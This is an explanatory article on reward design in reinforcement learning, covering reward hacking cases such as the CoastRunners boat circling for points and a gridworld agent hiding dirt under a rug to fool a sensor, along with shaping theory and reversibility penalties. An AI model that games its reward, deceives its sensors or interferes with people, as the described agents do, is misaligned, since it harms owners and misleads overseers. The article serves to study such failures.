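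OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route but does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. Its boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored on average 20% more than human players.

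OpenAI suggested three remedies but did not report testing them on the boat. An agent could learn by imitating people, most of whom would try to finish the race. People could rate its performance, and OpenAI thought a very small amount of such feedback might have been enough. Or the agent could train on many similar games and infer that the goal of a race is to finish, though OpenAI warned that it might carry over the wrong lesson.

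*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) classifies the boat's targets as a badly designed shaping reward, meaning one added to guide learning. By OpenAI's account, the targets were how the game keeps score, so the problem arose without anyone adding such a reward. The paper also points out that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate solution that a poorer one would miss. This matters for the premise that the agent maximises its return. A weak learner may behave well under a bad reward because it never finds a way to exploit it, while a better learner trained on the same reward may find one.

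All three cases show an agent collecting the same reward repeatedly, but none shows an agent damaging something and then repairing it. The bicycle comes closest because it has to lose ground before it can earn reward for regaining it, but this doesn't damage anything people wanted intact. The soccer player only needs to touch the ball again. The game restores the boat's targets, so the boat doesn't create its own opportunities for reward.

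A faulty reward can also be learned rather than written by a designer. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) discusses Atari agents that Ibarz and colleagues trained in 2018 on learned reward functions, which tended to reward the agents for merely being close to success. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, and finishing the level ends the game. The agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely, collecting reward that would have stopped if it had finished. In another game, the agent moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding and seldom jumped up to catch him. A cleaner that earns points only while there is cleaning left to do has a similar incentive not to finish.

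### The nearest thing to a trained mess-maker

Leaving aside language models trained to correct their own errors, a limited search of research papers up to October 2026 found no trained agent that made a mess in order to clean it up. The closest example is an agent that hides dirt. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a five-by-five grid with four pieces of dirt and a bin. The agent can move in four directions, vacuum up a piece of dirt and carry it to the bin, or cover dirt with a rug. The proxy reward comes from a cheap sensor that counts the squares that look clean, including those under a rug. The true reward counts the pieces of dirt that reach the bin.

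Osei first compared two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. Their average sensor scores were nearly equal, at 24.0 for one that always covered dirt and 23.9 for an honest one, but their true rewards averaged 0 and 3.6. Osei then trained a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the return from each action, for 500 episodes of 40 steps, using only the sensor's score and some extra guidance about where to go. The trained policy scored 23 on the sensor, covered two pieces of dirt and delivered none.

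A second network faced a penalty of 2 points each time it covered dirt, and another 2 if it was still carrying dirt when the episode ended. It also scored 23, but it covered nothing and delivered two pieces out of four. Covering dirt raises the sensor's count by 1, so by the break-even reasoning a penalty of 2 is more than enough to make it unprofitable. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because Osei trained this network for 800 episodes and drew half of each training batch from demonstrations of honest delivery. In an earlier version, newer experience overwrote the demonstrations, and the agent's true reward fell back towards that of the first network. Making it unprofitable to hide dirt did not by itself teach the agent the longer route to the bin.

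The results also come from a single layout, and two of Osei's figures are inconsistent. Both agents start from the same grid and finish with the same sensor score, yet Osei gives the total rise in that score as 2 for the first and 3 for the second. This doesn't affect the main finding, since the first agent delivered nothing whichever figure is correct, but it weakens Osei's claim to have checked the accounting exactly.

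Osei's agent could not have learned a damage-and-repair loop because it has no action that makes dirt. Once it picks up a piece, it can put it down only in the bin. The textbook's vacuum world has the same restriction, and this omission probably explains the lack of examples better than any difficulty in learning the loop. A student could train an agent on the running example in an afternoon, and several may have done so without thinking the result worth publishing. There is a lack of evidence from richer settings, where the agent would have to discover for itself that it can earn reward by breaking something and repairing it.

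If the agent in Osei's grid could also drop dirt back on the floor, that alone would not produce the loop. The training reward follows the change in the sensor's count, so it would fall again when the agent dropped the dirt, as a score for the dirt in the bag would. The measure that Osei treats as the true reward is easier to exploit. It is a running total of disposals, so an agent that could reach into the bin could dispose of the same dirt twice and have it counted both times.

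## Rewards for states and for signed changes

Three other kinds of reward remove the profit that the event reward gives the loop. A state reward pays at every step for the condition of the object, no matter how the object got that way. A signed-change reward pays for each improvement and charges the same amount for each deterioration. *Potential-based shaping* gives every state a number, called its potential, and rewards each step by comparing the potentials before and after it:

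$$F(s, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here s is the state before the step, s′ is the state after it, and Φ (phi) is the potential. In the running example, a clean object has potential 1 and a dirty one has potential 0. The table shows the value of each reward for a single step, then the returns from a clean start with γ = 0.9. It includes the event reward for comparison.

| Reward | Clean to dirty | Dirty to clean | Stays clean | Stays dirty | Return from the loop | Return from leaving it alone |
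|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event reward | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4.74 | 0 |
| State reward | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4.74 | 10 |
| Signed-change reward | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.53 | 0 |
| Potential-based shaping | −1 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The break-and-repair loop receives the same reward under the state reward as under the event reward. But under the state reward, an agent is also rewarded for leaving a clean object alone, and twice as often as for the loop. In this small world the state reward is the true objective, so an agent can't do well on one and badly on the other.

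Under the signed-change reward, the loop returns −1 + 0.9 − 0.81 + 0.73 − …, which sums to −1/1.9, or about −0.53. Each round starts with a one-point penalty, and the reward for cleaning comes a step later, when it counts for only 0.9 as much. Under shaping, the loop earns the same return as leaving the object alone.

If the object starts dirty, cleaning it once and then waiting returns 10 under the state reward and 1 under the signed-change reward, which is more than looping or doing nothing returns under either. Under shaping, all three return 0. This tie is a problem because the agent has no incentive to clean the object.

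### The theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell

A shaping reward is meant to be added to another reward that sets the task. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding a reward of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) does not change which policies are optimal. This holds for any potential function Φ, even a badly chosen one.

The proof for endless tasks is short. Suppose the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The added rewards, with the usual discounting, are

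$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)] + \dots$$

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second takes it away again. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third takes that away. This cancelling is called telescoping, and after T steps it leaves only

$$\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potentials stay within fixed limits and γ is below 1, the first term shrinks towards zero as T grows. The second depends only on where the agent started. Shaping therefore lowers the return of every policy by the same amount, Φ(s₀), and cannot change how policies rank. Klassen points out that policies close to the best also stay close to the best, which matters because real learning programs seldom find the best one.

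The same formula gives the reward for a loop. If the agent leaves state s and is back there after n steps, then s₀ and s_T are both s, and the total is

$$(\gamma^n - 1)\Phi(s)$$

For one round from clean to dirty and back, this is 0.81 − 1, or −0.19. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, describes shaping as guaranteeing that no cycle yields a net benefit. A cycle's total can still be positive, because γⁿ − 1 is negative and the potential may be negative too. If a dirty object has potential −1 and a clean one 0, a round that starts and ends dirty earns 0.19, but so does waiting beside the dirty object for two steps. The agent gains nothing by going round a loop, because it would earn exactly the same by standing still for the same time. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes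 that single steps within a loop may well earn a positive reward, and that the guarantee is only that no policy can raise its return by looping.

### Why no other form is always safe

The 1999 theorem also has a converse. Besides the changes the theorem allows, a designer can safely multiply all rewards by a positive number. Any other change to the reward may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

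Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) help to explain why in *Calculus on MDPs*. They prove that if an added reward gives the same total on every endless route from a given starting state, it must be a difference of potentials. Any other addition must therefore give more on one route than on another from the same start. Somebody can then set a task in which the route with less added reward is slightly better, and the addition will send the agent the wrong way. This assumes that the agent can choose between the routes, which Jenner and colleagues include as a condition. They also show that knowing certain moves are impossible doesn't help the designer much, since potentials remain the only safe form if the addition has to work for every task.

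The converse is weaker than it may sound, because a designer usually has one task in mind. Suppose a designer gives the state reward in the running example and adds a penalty of 5 for making a clean object dirty. The penalty isn't a difference of potentials, because the agent doesn't get the 5 back for cleaning the object. It does no harm here, since the best policy never dirties the object even without it. In a kitchen, the same penalty might stop a robot from cooking. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies in one task, and the set contains more than differences of potentials.

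### What happens without the discount

Parr notes that in practice people sometimes leave out the discount and pay Φ(s′) − Φ(s). In the running example, that is the signed-change reward. A little algebra shows what the omission does:

$$\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = [\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)] + (1-\gamma)\Phi(s')$$

The part in brackets is shaping, which doesn't affect the choice of policy. The rest is a state reward multiplied by 1 − γ, which is 0.1 here. The signed-change return from a clean start is therefore a tenth of the state-reward return, minus 1. This matches the table, where 0.474 − 1 is about −0.53 and 1 − 1 is 0. When nothing else affects the score, the two rewards rank all policies identically.

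But something else usually does, and then the difference in size matters. If cleaning takes effort that counts against the agent's return, the state reward makes it worth cleaning a dirty object for a penalty of up to 10 points, but the signed-change reward only for a penalty of up to 1. A smaller extra reward is also enough to make the loop worthwhile under the signed-change reward. Suppose a pleased customer gives the robot a small tip each time it cleans something, and the tip counts towards its return. Under the signed-change reward, the robot loses 1 point when it dirties something and gains 1 point plus the tip when it cleans it a step later, so a tip of 0.12 is enough to make the loop worthwhile. Under the state reward, the tip would have to exceed 1.11. The signed-change threshold also falls as the agent discounts future rewards less. At γ = 0.99, a tip of just over 0.01 would be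 enough.

### Shaping sets no task

An agent that receives only shaping rewards has no reason to prefer one policy to another. Wiewiora compares two learning programs that each keep a table of estimated returns, with one entry for each action in each state. The first program receives shaping rewards. The second receives none, but its estimates start out higher by Φ(s). Given the same experience, both tables change by the same amounts. The two programs also behave identically under almost all the usual rules for choosing actions, so shaping is equivalent to a first guess about which states are good.

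In the running example, the second program starts by valuing a clean object at 1 and a dirty one at 0. Once it has tried cleaning, it will at first prefer cleaning a dirty object to leaving it dirty. But no reward ever arrives to confirm the guess, and as its estimates fall towards zero the preference fades. (Bahrpeyma cautions that the equivalence may not hold for neural networks, which don't keep a separate estimate for each state.)

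The task therefore needs its own reward, and shaping will not correct a bad one. If a designer keeps the event reward and adds shaping, the loop returns 4.74 − 1 = 3.74 from a clean start, while leaving the object alone returns −1. Shaping lowers both returns by 1, so the gap is still 4.74. By the theorem, shaping preserves the best policy under the task reward, and the loop is the best policy when the event reward is used as the task reward.

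The potential can also depend on the action, so that cleaning itself carries a bonus. Behboudian and colleagues explain that the agent must then correct for the bonus when it chooses what to do. If choosing to clean a dirty object has a potential of 1, the learned estimate for cleaning comes out 1 point too low, and an agent that acts on the raw estimates may not clean at all.

### How the charge for damage goes missing

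A signed-change reward works only if the agent loses reward when it does damage. In *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Grześ (2017) attributes some early failures of shaping to a missing penalty. Agents lost no reward for leaving an area, so they could gain more by repeatedly leaving and returning. The best-known case is an agent that learned to ride a bicycle in circles.

The penalty for breaking things can also disappear by accident. If a training program replaces negative rewards with zero, perhaps to keep the numbers in a convenient range, it turns a signed-change reward into an event reward. Someone reading only the reward formula would not see this.

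Changing the rates creates another opening. Suppose the designer doubles the payment for cleaning and the charge for dirtying, starting from the next step. An agent beside a clean object can dirty it now for 1 point and clean it afterwards for 2, which is worth −1 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.8. Waiting earns nothing. Potential-based shaping avoids this if the reward program values each state at the rate in force when the agent is there. Bahrpeyma gives the rule, from work by Devlin and Kudenko in 2012, as

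$$F_k(s, s') = \gamma\Phi_{k+1}(s') - \Phi_k(s)$$

where k is the number of the step. If the value of a clean object doubles, an agent that has left it clean gains from the increase too, so dirtying it brings no advantage. The rule is easy to break in practice. Many learning programs store past steps and learn from them again later. If the program updates the potential on arrival but keeps the old one on departure, the terms no longer cancel.

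The effect of a sensor that misses damage depends on how the designer uses it. Suppose one device detects spills and another counts cleanings. If the first misses enough spills and the second counts every cleaning, the agent can gain reward by repeatedly spilling and cleaning. Suppose instead that a single camera reports whether the object looks clean, and the program bases the reward on the change from one reading to the next. If the camera misses the dirt, it also records no improvement when the agent cleans it up, so the agent gets no reward for the repair. However often the readings are wrong, the loop yields no net reward, because every rise in the reading has to follow a fall.

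That protection depends on an unbroken series of readings. If the program takes a new baseline each morning, a robot can dirty the floor after the last reading of the evening and earn points for cleaning it the next day. If the program instead compared the first reading of the morning with the last one from the evening before, the robot would lose points for any dirt added in between.

An unbroken series also doesn't stop an agent from hiding dirt, because the rug in Osei's grid would still raise the reading. Such mistakes do much less harm in shaping. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) takes its potentials from an AI model that interprets images and text, and relies on the theorem to keep errors in them from changing the best policy. If the model rated a dirty floor above a clean one, the agent might learn more slowly, but a sound task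 reward would still favour the clean floor. If the same ratings were used as a state reward, the best policy would be to dirty the floor.

A true difference of potentials gives the best policy nothing to exploit, provided that the program computes it and handles the end of the task correctly. It is therefore an exception to the warning in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey of methods for training language models, that each additional shaping component gives the policy something new to exploit. The warning is sound for added rewards in general.

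### Scores at the end and the last state

Inspecting a room once at the end of a shift takes less work than inspecting it at every step. Suppose the agent gets 1 point if the object is clean at the end of the tenth step and nothing before that. If the object starts clean, an agent that repeatedly dirties and cleans it earns the same as one that leaves it alone, because five rounds of dirtying and cleaning take exactly ten steps. The score also doesn't reflect harm that leaves no trace in the final state.

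If cleaning takes effort, the agent does best by delaying it. Suppose the object starts dirty and cleaning carries a penalty of 0.5. A point at the tenth step is worth 0.39 at the start, so cleaning at once returns 0.39 − 0.5 = −0.11, which is worse than doing nothing. Waiting until the last step to clean discounts the penalty too, and returns 0.19. The best policy is therefore to leave the object dirty for nine of the ten steps. A state reward given at every step would make the agent clean it immediately.

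Shaping has a problem in tasks that stop after N steps, because the telescoping sum leaves the term γᴺΦ(s_N) and the agent can influence which state comes last. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step cancels the potential added by the previous step, but no step follows the final one to cancel the potential it added.

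Grześ gives an example with two places to stop. The first has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10. An agent one step away from both should choose the second. With shaping, however, it receives 1,000γ for entering the first and 100 + 10γ for entering the second, ignoring the potential of its current state, which affects both equally. It chooses wrongly whenever γ is greater than 10/99, or about 0.1, and almost every agent that researchers train has a γ above that.

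The remedy is to set the potential to zero in whichever state the run stops. Grześ had earlier proposed making the shaping reward zero for the last step, but found that this only moved the problem back one step, since the states just before the end can have misleading potentials too. If the program cuts off every run after a fixed number of steps, any state might be the last one. A state's potential has to be zero in runs that end there, but it can keep its usual value in runs that continue.

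### Keeping the room clean by emptying it

The state reward avoids the problems caused by episode endings and missing penalties, but it rewards the agent for a clean room even if nobody can use it.

Suppose there is a one-in-four chance between steps that people come in and dirty a clean object, and that the agent loses 0.5 points each time it cleans. An agent that cleans up promptly still ends every step with the object clean, but from the second step onwards it loses an average of 0.125 points per step to cleaning, so its return is about 8.88. If it can instead use the first step to lock the door, nobody brings in any more dirt and its return is 10. If cleaning carried no penalty, locking the door would gain nothing with only one object, but it would still raise the return in a room where people make messes faster than the agent can clear them. A signed-change reward creates the same incentive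 if it penalizes the agent for dirt that other people bring in. Locking the door is interference, and a designer might reasonably have chosen the reward that encourages it in order to prevent the damage-and-repair loop.

The agent could also throw the object away. Whether this earns a higher return than cleaning depends on how the designer scores clean and dirty objects. A designer can give 1 point for a clean object and 0 for a dirty one, or 0 for a clean object and −1 for a dirty one. These versions rank all policies identically as long as the object stays in the room, because they always differ by one point per step, but not once the agent can throw it away. With people still coming in and the same penalty for cleaning, throwing the object away returns 0 under both versions. Prompt cleaning returns 8.88 under the first and about −1.13 under the second, so throwing the object away beats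 prompt cleaning only under the second.

Rewarding clean objects therefore discourages the agent from throwing them away, but it also gives the agent a reason to bring in more, such as a cupboard full of clean cups. Rewarding the *share* of objects that are clean doesn't solve the problem either. If one cup in ten has a stubborn stain, throwing it away raises the score from 90% to 100%. Russell and Norvig suggest giving a point for each clean square of floor. This avoids the difficulty because a robot can't easily add or remove squares, but it doesn't solve the problem of the door.

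### Paying only for damage the agent did not cause

A designer might keep the event reward but withhold it when an agent cleans up its own mess. People often hold human cleaners to the same rule. In the running example, only the agent can make the object dirty, so the loop of dirtying and cleaning it would then earn no reward.

If a robot gets an event reward only for cleaning up messes it didn't cause, it has no reason to mop up something it spills by accident. The designer can deal with this by keeping the event reward for messes made by others and applying a signed-change reward to the robot's own. The robot then loses a point for a spill and gets it back for mopping.

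The rule also reverses the incentive to keep people out, because an agent that earns points for cleaning up other people's dirt gains by letting them in. If the door stays shut and there is no dust, an agent that starts with a clean object earns nothing. If it uses the first step to prop the door open, and people then dirty the object one time in four, its return is 2.25 when cleaning carries no penalty. The rule prevents this only if the agent counts as having caused the dirt.

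A common test of cause is whether the damage would have happened without the agent's action. By this test, the agent caused the mud, because nobody would have come in through a closed door. But an agent that opened the door only to air the room would also count as the cause, and would get no points for cleaning up afterwards.

The test fails in the other direction when the damage has more than one sufficient cause. If a robot spills coffee on a floor that a visitor is about to muddy, the floor would have been dirty anyway, so by this test the robot did not cause the damage and is rewarded for cleaning it up. The robot is also rewarded for replacing a pipe that burst while it ignored the drip, unless the rule covers damage it failed to prevent. Covering that damage requires judging what the robot could have known and done, and which of its other jobs it should have left.

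Even a fallible judgement of cause can help, however. Suppose that the program wrongly attributes the agent's own dirt to other people with probability m, and charges the agent c points whenever it attributes the dirt correctly. The agent is paid for cleaning only when the program has made a mistake. The loop then pays if

$$c < \frac{\gamma m}{1-m}$$

With γ = 0.9 and one mistake in ten, any penalty above 0.1 stops the loop. Under the ordinary event reward, a program that detected nine messes in ten would need a penalty above 1. Most of the deterrence therefore comes from withholding the reward.

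An agent that maximises its return will favour whichever kind of mess the program is most likely to attribute to somebody else, rather than a typical one. The program might correctly attribute to the robot nearly every spill on its own brush, but hardly any of the mud that comes through a door it has propped open. For that mud, m is close to 1, so the penalty needed to stop the loop is very large.

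With two robots, the program can correctly identify the cause of every mess and still fail. Each robot dirties an object and then cleans the one the other dirtied. Neither is rewarded for cleaning its own mess, yet each gets a return of 4.74 from a clean start, the same as a single robot would under the event reward. Robots that share a score raise it directly by making work for each other, while robots that learn from separate scores each need some reason to keep doing so. The designer can prevent this by treating the pair as one agent, but must then decide whether to include a contractor or a second copy of the program in that agent.

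## Reversibility, and whether repair cancels the harm

A designer who can't tell who caused a mess might instead penalise the agent for any change it can't undo. This rule needs no list of objects worth protecting, and it gives the agent a reason not to break vases or delete files. But it does little to stop a damage-and-repair loop, because the agent undoes the damage in every round.

*There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, 2021) defines the *degree of reversibility* of an action as the highest probability, under any policy, that the agent later returns to the state it was in before the action. The action is reversible if this probability is 1 and irreversible if it is 0.

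Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use a measure that can also take account of how long the return takes. They define the *reachability* of state y from state x as

$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

Here $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy π takes to reach y from x, and 𝔼 is the average over chance events. A run that never reaches y counts as 0. The discount factor for reachability, $\gamma_r$, is separate from the γ that discounts rewards. It can equal 1, in which case every run that reaches y counts as 1, however long it takes, and R is the highest probability of reaching y. If $\gamma_r$ is below 1, R also depends on how soon the agent reaches y.

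The table shows the reachability of the clean state from the dirty one under different assumptions about cleaning.

| Cleaning | Undiscounted ($\gamma_r$ = 1) | Discounted ($\gamma_r$ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Always works, takes one step | 1 | 0.9 |
| Always works, takes ten steps | 1 | 0.35 |
| Works three times in four, and the agent can try again | 1 | 0.87 |
| Works three times in four, and failure is final | 0.75 | 0.675 |
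| Never works | 0 | 0 |

Krakovna and colleagues calculate the penalty by subtracting reachability from 1 and multiplying the result by a weight. They point out that the undiscounted version penalises only irreversible changes. In the running example, the agent can undo any action at the next step, so this penalty is always zero and the loop still returns 4.74. With $\gamma_r$ = 0.9, the penalty for dirtying a clean object is 0.1 times the weight, which stops the loop only if the weight is above 9.

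The undiscounted penalty doesn't require the agent to make the repair. An agent that dirties the object and leaves it dirty has also done something reversible. In one of Leike and colleagues' test environments, a box stands between the agent and its goal. The agent should push the box to the right, where it could still move it back, rather than down into a corner, but it doesn't have to put the box back.

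An experiment with a simulated robot arm shows how much damage a measure of reversibility can leave out. Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, trained the arm to move objects around a table. In one version, an object that went over the edge was out of reach for good, while in the other a shelf just below the edge caught it. Objects left the table equally often in both versions. As the edge came closer to the target positions, the share of runs that ended in an irrecoverable state rose to nearly 100% without the shelf but stayed at zero with it. This measure suited Shaik and Venkataraman's question, which was whether a robot could keep training without human help. But an owner who wanted the objects to stay on the table would need to know how often they left it, which this measure doesn't count.

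A penalty on irreversible change does help when repair is impossible or incomplete. A robot that earns a point for sweeping up broken vases can't restore them, so a penalty calculated separately for each action applies to every vase it breaks. If the penalty depends only on whether the robot can still return to the starting state, it applies once the first vase is broken, and breaking more vases doesn't increase it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, give the example of a robot making an omelette. Because the robot has to break an egg, a reward for being able to return to the starting state doesn't discourage it from also setting the kitchen on fire.

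### Conditions to protect and conditions to restore

Planning researchers had already distinguished leaving something alone from putting it back afterwards. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) studied programs that plan a sequence of actions before carrying it out. They imagined a robot that fills a pothole as instructed but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. To prevent such results, they proposed two kinds of instruction. A *dont-disturb* condition must hold after every action in the plan, while a *restore* condition must hold only once the plan is complete. For example, a user might use *dont-disturb* to stop the program from deleting any file that has no backup on tape, and *restore* to make it recompress any file it uncompresses along the way.

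Weld and Etzioni rank dont-disturb conditions above the user's commands and restore conditions below them. The program should therefore refuse to free disk space if it can do so only by deleting a valuable file, but it should obey a command even if it has to leave a file uncompressed.

Suppose the object in the running example starts clean. If "the object is clean" is a restore condition, the agent can dirty and clean it any number of times, as long as the object is clean at the end. If it is a dont-disturb condition, the agent can't dirty the object even once.

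The result is less clear if the object starts dirty. Weld and Etzioni say in their prose explanation that no action may make a dont-disturb condition false, which would prevent the agent from cleaning the object and then dirtying it again. But their formal definition protects only conditions that hold at the start, so an agent could clean an object that starts dirty and then dirty it again without violating the definition. This gap did no harm in their setting because their planner accepted any plan that achieved the goal and met the constraints, and repeating the loop earned no reward.

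Weld and Etzioni's planner first plans the task without considering the mess, then adds steps to clean up, and abandons any clean-up goal it can't achieve. They acknowledge that it may therefore choose an action that leaves a permanent mess when a tidier one was available. They had not encountered this problem in the cases they studied, partly because most actions in software and kitchens are reversible.

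Somebody still has to decide which conditions belong in which group. A dont-disturb condition on the position of every sofa would stop a robot from moving them to vacuum underneath. If a hospital's power supply had only a restore condition, the robot could switch it off as long as it switched it back on. Leike and colleagues cite Weld and Etzioni's constraints as an example of a laborious approach that breaks easily.

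### When two states are the same

Whether the agent has returned to an earlier state depends on what the description of the state records. The table gives three examples.

| After the repair | Same state if the description records | Different state if it also records |
|---|---|---|
| A vase glued back together | whether the vase is in one piece | cracks |
| An identical replacement vase | shape, colour and position | which vase it is |
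| A file restored from a copy | the file's contents | the date of the last change |

Researchers can disagree about whether an action is reversible even in a very small environment. Leike and colleagues treat pushing the box to the right as reversible, because the agent can push it back. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* uses the same environment but classes the push as irreversible, because pushing the box back to its original position leaves the agent on the other side of it.

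To test whether undoing an action works in software, Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, first had to decide which parts of the state to compare. For Git, a program that keeps successive versions of files, they compared the current version, the working files, the changes waiting for the next version and any unfinished merge. They ignored some timestamps and internal logs. For the database program SQLite, they compared the tables and their contents but not the layout of the file on disk. Even with these exclusions, deleting a newly created table sometimes left an empty internal table that had not been there before. The standard way of undoing a Git commit also failed to restore an unfinished merge.

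Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 software tools by how fully a user could undo their effects. Sufi then reviewed 150 of them using AI suggestions and gave ratings for 148. Of these, 75 matched the original rating and 67 were stricter. The differences came partly from assumptions about who might have seen a change and who could reverse it. Because Sufi was the only reviewer and had worked on the original study, the review can't establish which ratings are right, but it suggests that people can't judge reversibility from a tool's description alone.

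A very detailed state description also causes problems. If it includes the time on a clock, the agent can never return to an earlier state. Even waiting is then irreversible, and an undiscounted penalty treats it the same as breaking a vase. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how software agents can revise work in progress, leaves elapsed time and computing costs out of the state because nobody can recover them and they don't affect what the agent should undo. This makes sense for an agent deciding how to correct a mistake, but it omits much of what a damage-and-repair loop wastes.

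### Costs that remain after a perfect repair

Even if the owner agrees on the description and the repair restores everything in it, the owner may still have lost something, such as the use of the object while it was damaged. A state reward accounts for this loss, which a comparison of only the first and last states misses.

Repair also takes materials and effort. Leike and colleagues suggested measuring a side effect by the cost of returning to an earlier state, and *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) develops such a measure. Its example is a program that shops online. Every action costs 1, except returning a delivered item, which costs 10. Undoing an order that has already shipped costs at least 12, because the program has to return the item, find it again and put it back in the basket. The total cost has no upper limit, because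 the item may become unavailable each time the program tries to add it. Canonaco and colleagues suggest that a program may need a person's approval before it takes an action if the cost of undoing that action has no acceptable upper limit.

However, their limit applies only to undoing a single action. If cleaning an object counts as 1 toward the limit, even a limit of 1 would let the agent dirty and clean it a thousand times without needing approval. To control the loop, the designer would need to limit the total across all rounds.

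The risk that a repair fails builds up in the same way. If each repair has a 1% chance of destroying the object, the object survives 100 rounds with probability

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

It has only an even chance of surviving 69. Shaik and Venkataraman use the same kind of product to show that a robot will eventually get stuck if its chance of entering an inescapable state never falls below some fixed level.

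This risk gives the agent little reason to stop. If a failed repair earns nothing and ends the loop, the return from a clean start falls only from 4.74 to 4.50, because the discount factor gives little weight to the later rounds the agent would lose. Dirtying the object no longer meets Grinsztajn and colleagues' definition of a reversible action, since its degree of reversibility is 0.99. Neither does carrying a vase across a room if there is any chance of dropping it. A usable rule therefore has to tolerate some risk, but tolerating a 1% risk for each action permits a 63% risk of a failed repair over 100 rounds.

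A repair can do harm of its own if other people have made changes in the meantime. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with files that an agent had edited and somebody else had then changed. Restoring the agent's saved copy brought back the original file but erased the other person's work. Merging the two sets of changes preserved the later work when it was in a separate paragraph, but left the conflict unresolved when the changes overlapped. Deleting a table that an agent had created could also erase a row that somebody else had added, even though the database then looked the same as before the agent acted.

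Some actions change what people know, and restoring a backup can't undo that. Deleting a public message doesn't make its readers forget it. Repair also can't undo an object's history, which can matter to people. A collector may pay less for a vase that a robot once broke, even if the repair is invisible, and its owner may have valued it as the vase a grandparent never let anyone touch.

Comparing the state before the damage with the state after the repair also doesn't show whether the owner consented. A neighbour who borrows a car without asking has still taken it, even if they return it undamaged and with a full tank. Waghmare and Sufi count an action as exactly reversible only if the user already has the authority to restore the earlier state. That authority is permission to make the repair, not to cause the damage.

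### Keeping a record of damage

A reward can depend on past damage only if the program keeps some record of it. If the state is just "clean" or "dirty", a clean object earns the same state reward whether the agent has never touched it or has dirtied and cleaned it a hundred times. The designer could add to the state a count of the times the agent has dirtied the object. One round of dirtying and cleaning would then lead from (clean, 0) to (clean, 1), and the agent could not return to (clean, 0) because the count never falls.

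A rule against irreversible actions would now prevent the loop, but it would also prevent legitimate cleaning. If the object starts in the state (dirty, 0), cleaning it leads to (clean, 0). The agent can't return to (dirty, 0), because dirtying the object again would lead to (dirty, 1). So both dirtying and cleaning are irreversible once the state includes the count.

It works better to use the count as the basis for a penalty. The designer could deduct h points at every step for each time the agent has dirtied the object. With γ = 0.9 and no end to the run, each act of dirtying then costs the agent a total of

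$$h + 0.9h + 0.81h + \dots = 10h$$

The agent loses reward by repeating the loop once this total exceeds 0.9, so h has to be above 0.09. This penalty continues after the repair, so it can represent harm that the repair leaves behind. A signed-change reward would instead give back the lost reward when the agent cleaned the object.

The designer could get the same effect without a count by deducting at least 0.9 points whenever the object goes from clean to dirty. The count is useful when the harm builds up, for example if every cleaning wears away some of the glaze and the tenth does more damage than the first. It also lets an inspector who comes only at the end of the shift see how often the agent dirtied the object.

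Using the count as a potential would achieve nothing. If the potential is −n, the agent loses 0.9 points when it first dirties the object but gains 0.1 at every later step. Those gains total 0.9 when discounted to the time of the damage, so they cancel the penalty exactly, as the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell implies.

The count would still miss any damage that the sensor missed or that the program attributed to somebody else.

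### Agents that learn what they can undo

The methods so far assume that the program can already tell which actions are reversible. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) had simulated robots learn this during training. A person usually has to put everything back between a robot's attempts at a task, which is slow. Eysenbach and colleagues trained one policy to do the task and a second, the reset policy, to return the world to a state like its starting one.

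The reset policy also limits what the first policy can do. Before each action, the program checks the estimated return for resetting the world afterwards. If resetting earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, this return is the estimated probability that the reset will succeed. When the estimate is too low, the program blocks the action and the reset policy takes over. A person steps in only after repeated resets have failed.

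In a small grid with squares the agent could not leave, raising the required estimate from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without increasing the steps needed to solve the task. On a puck-pushing task, the method learned somewhat more slowly than ordinary training but eventually earned the same reward with half as many manual resets.

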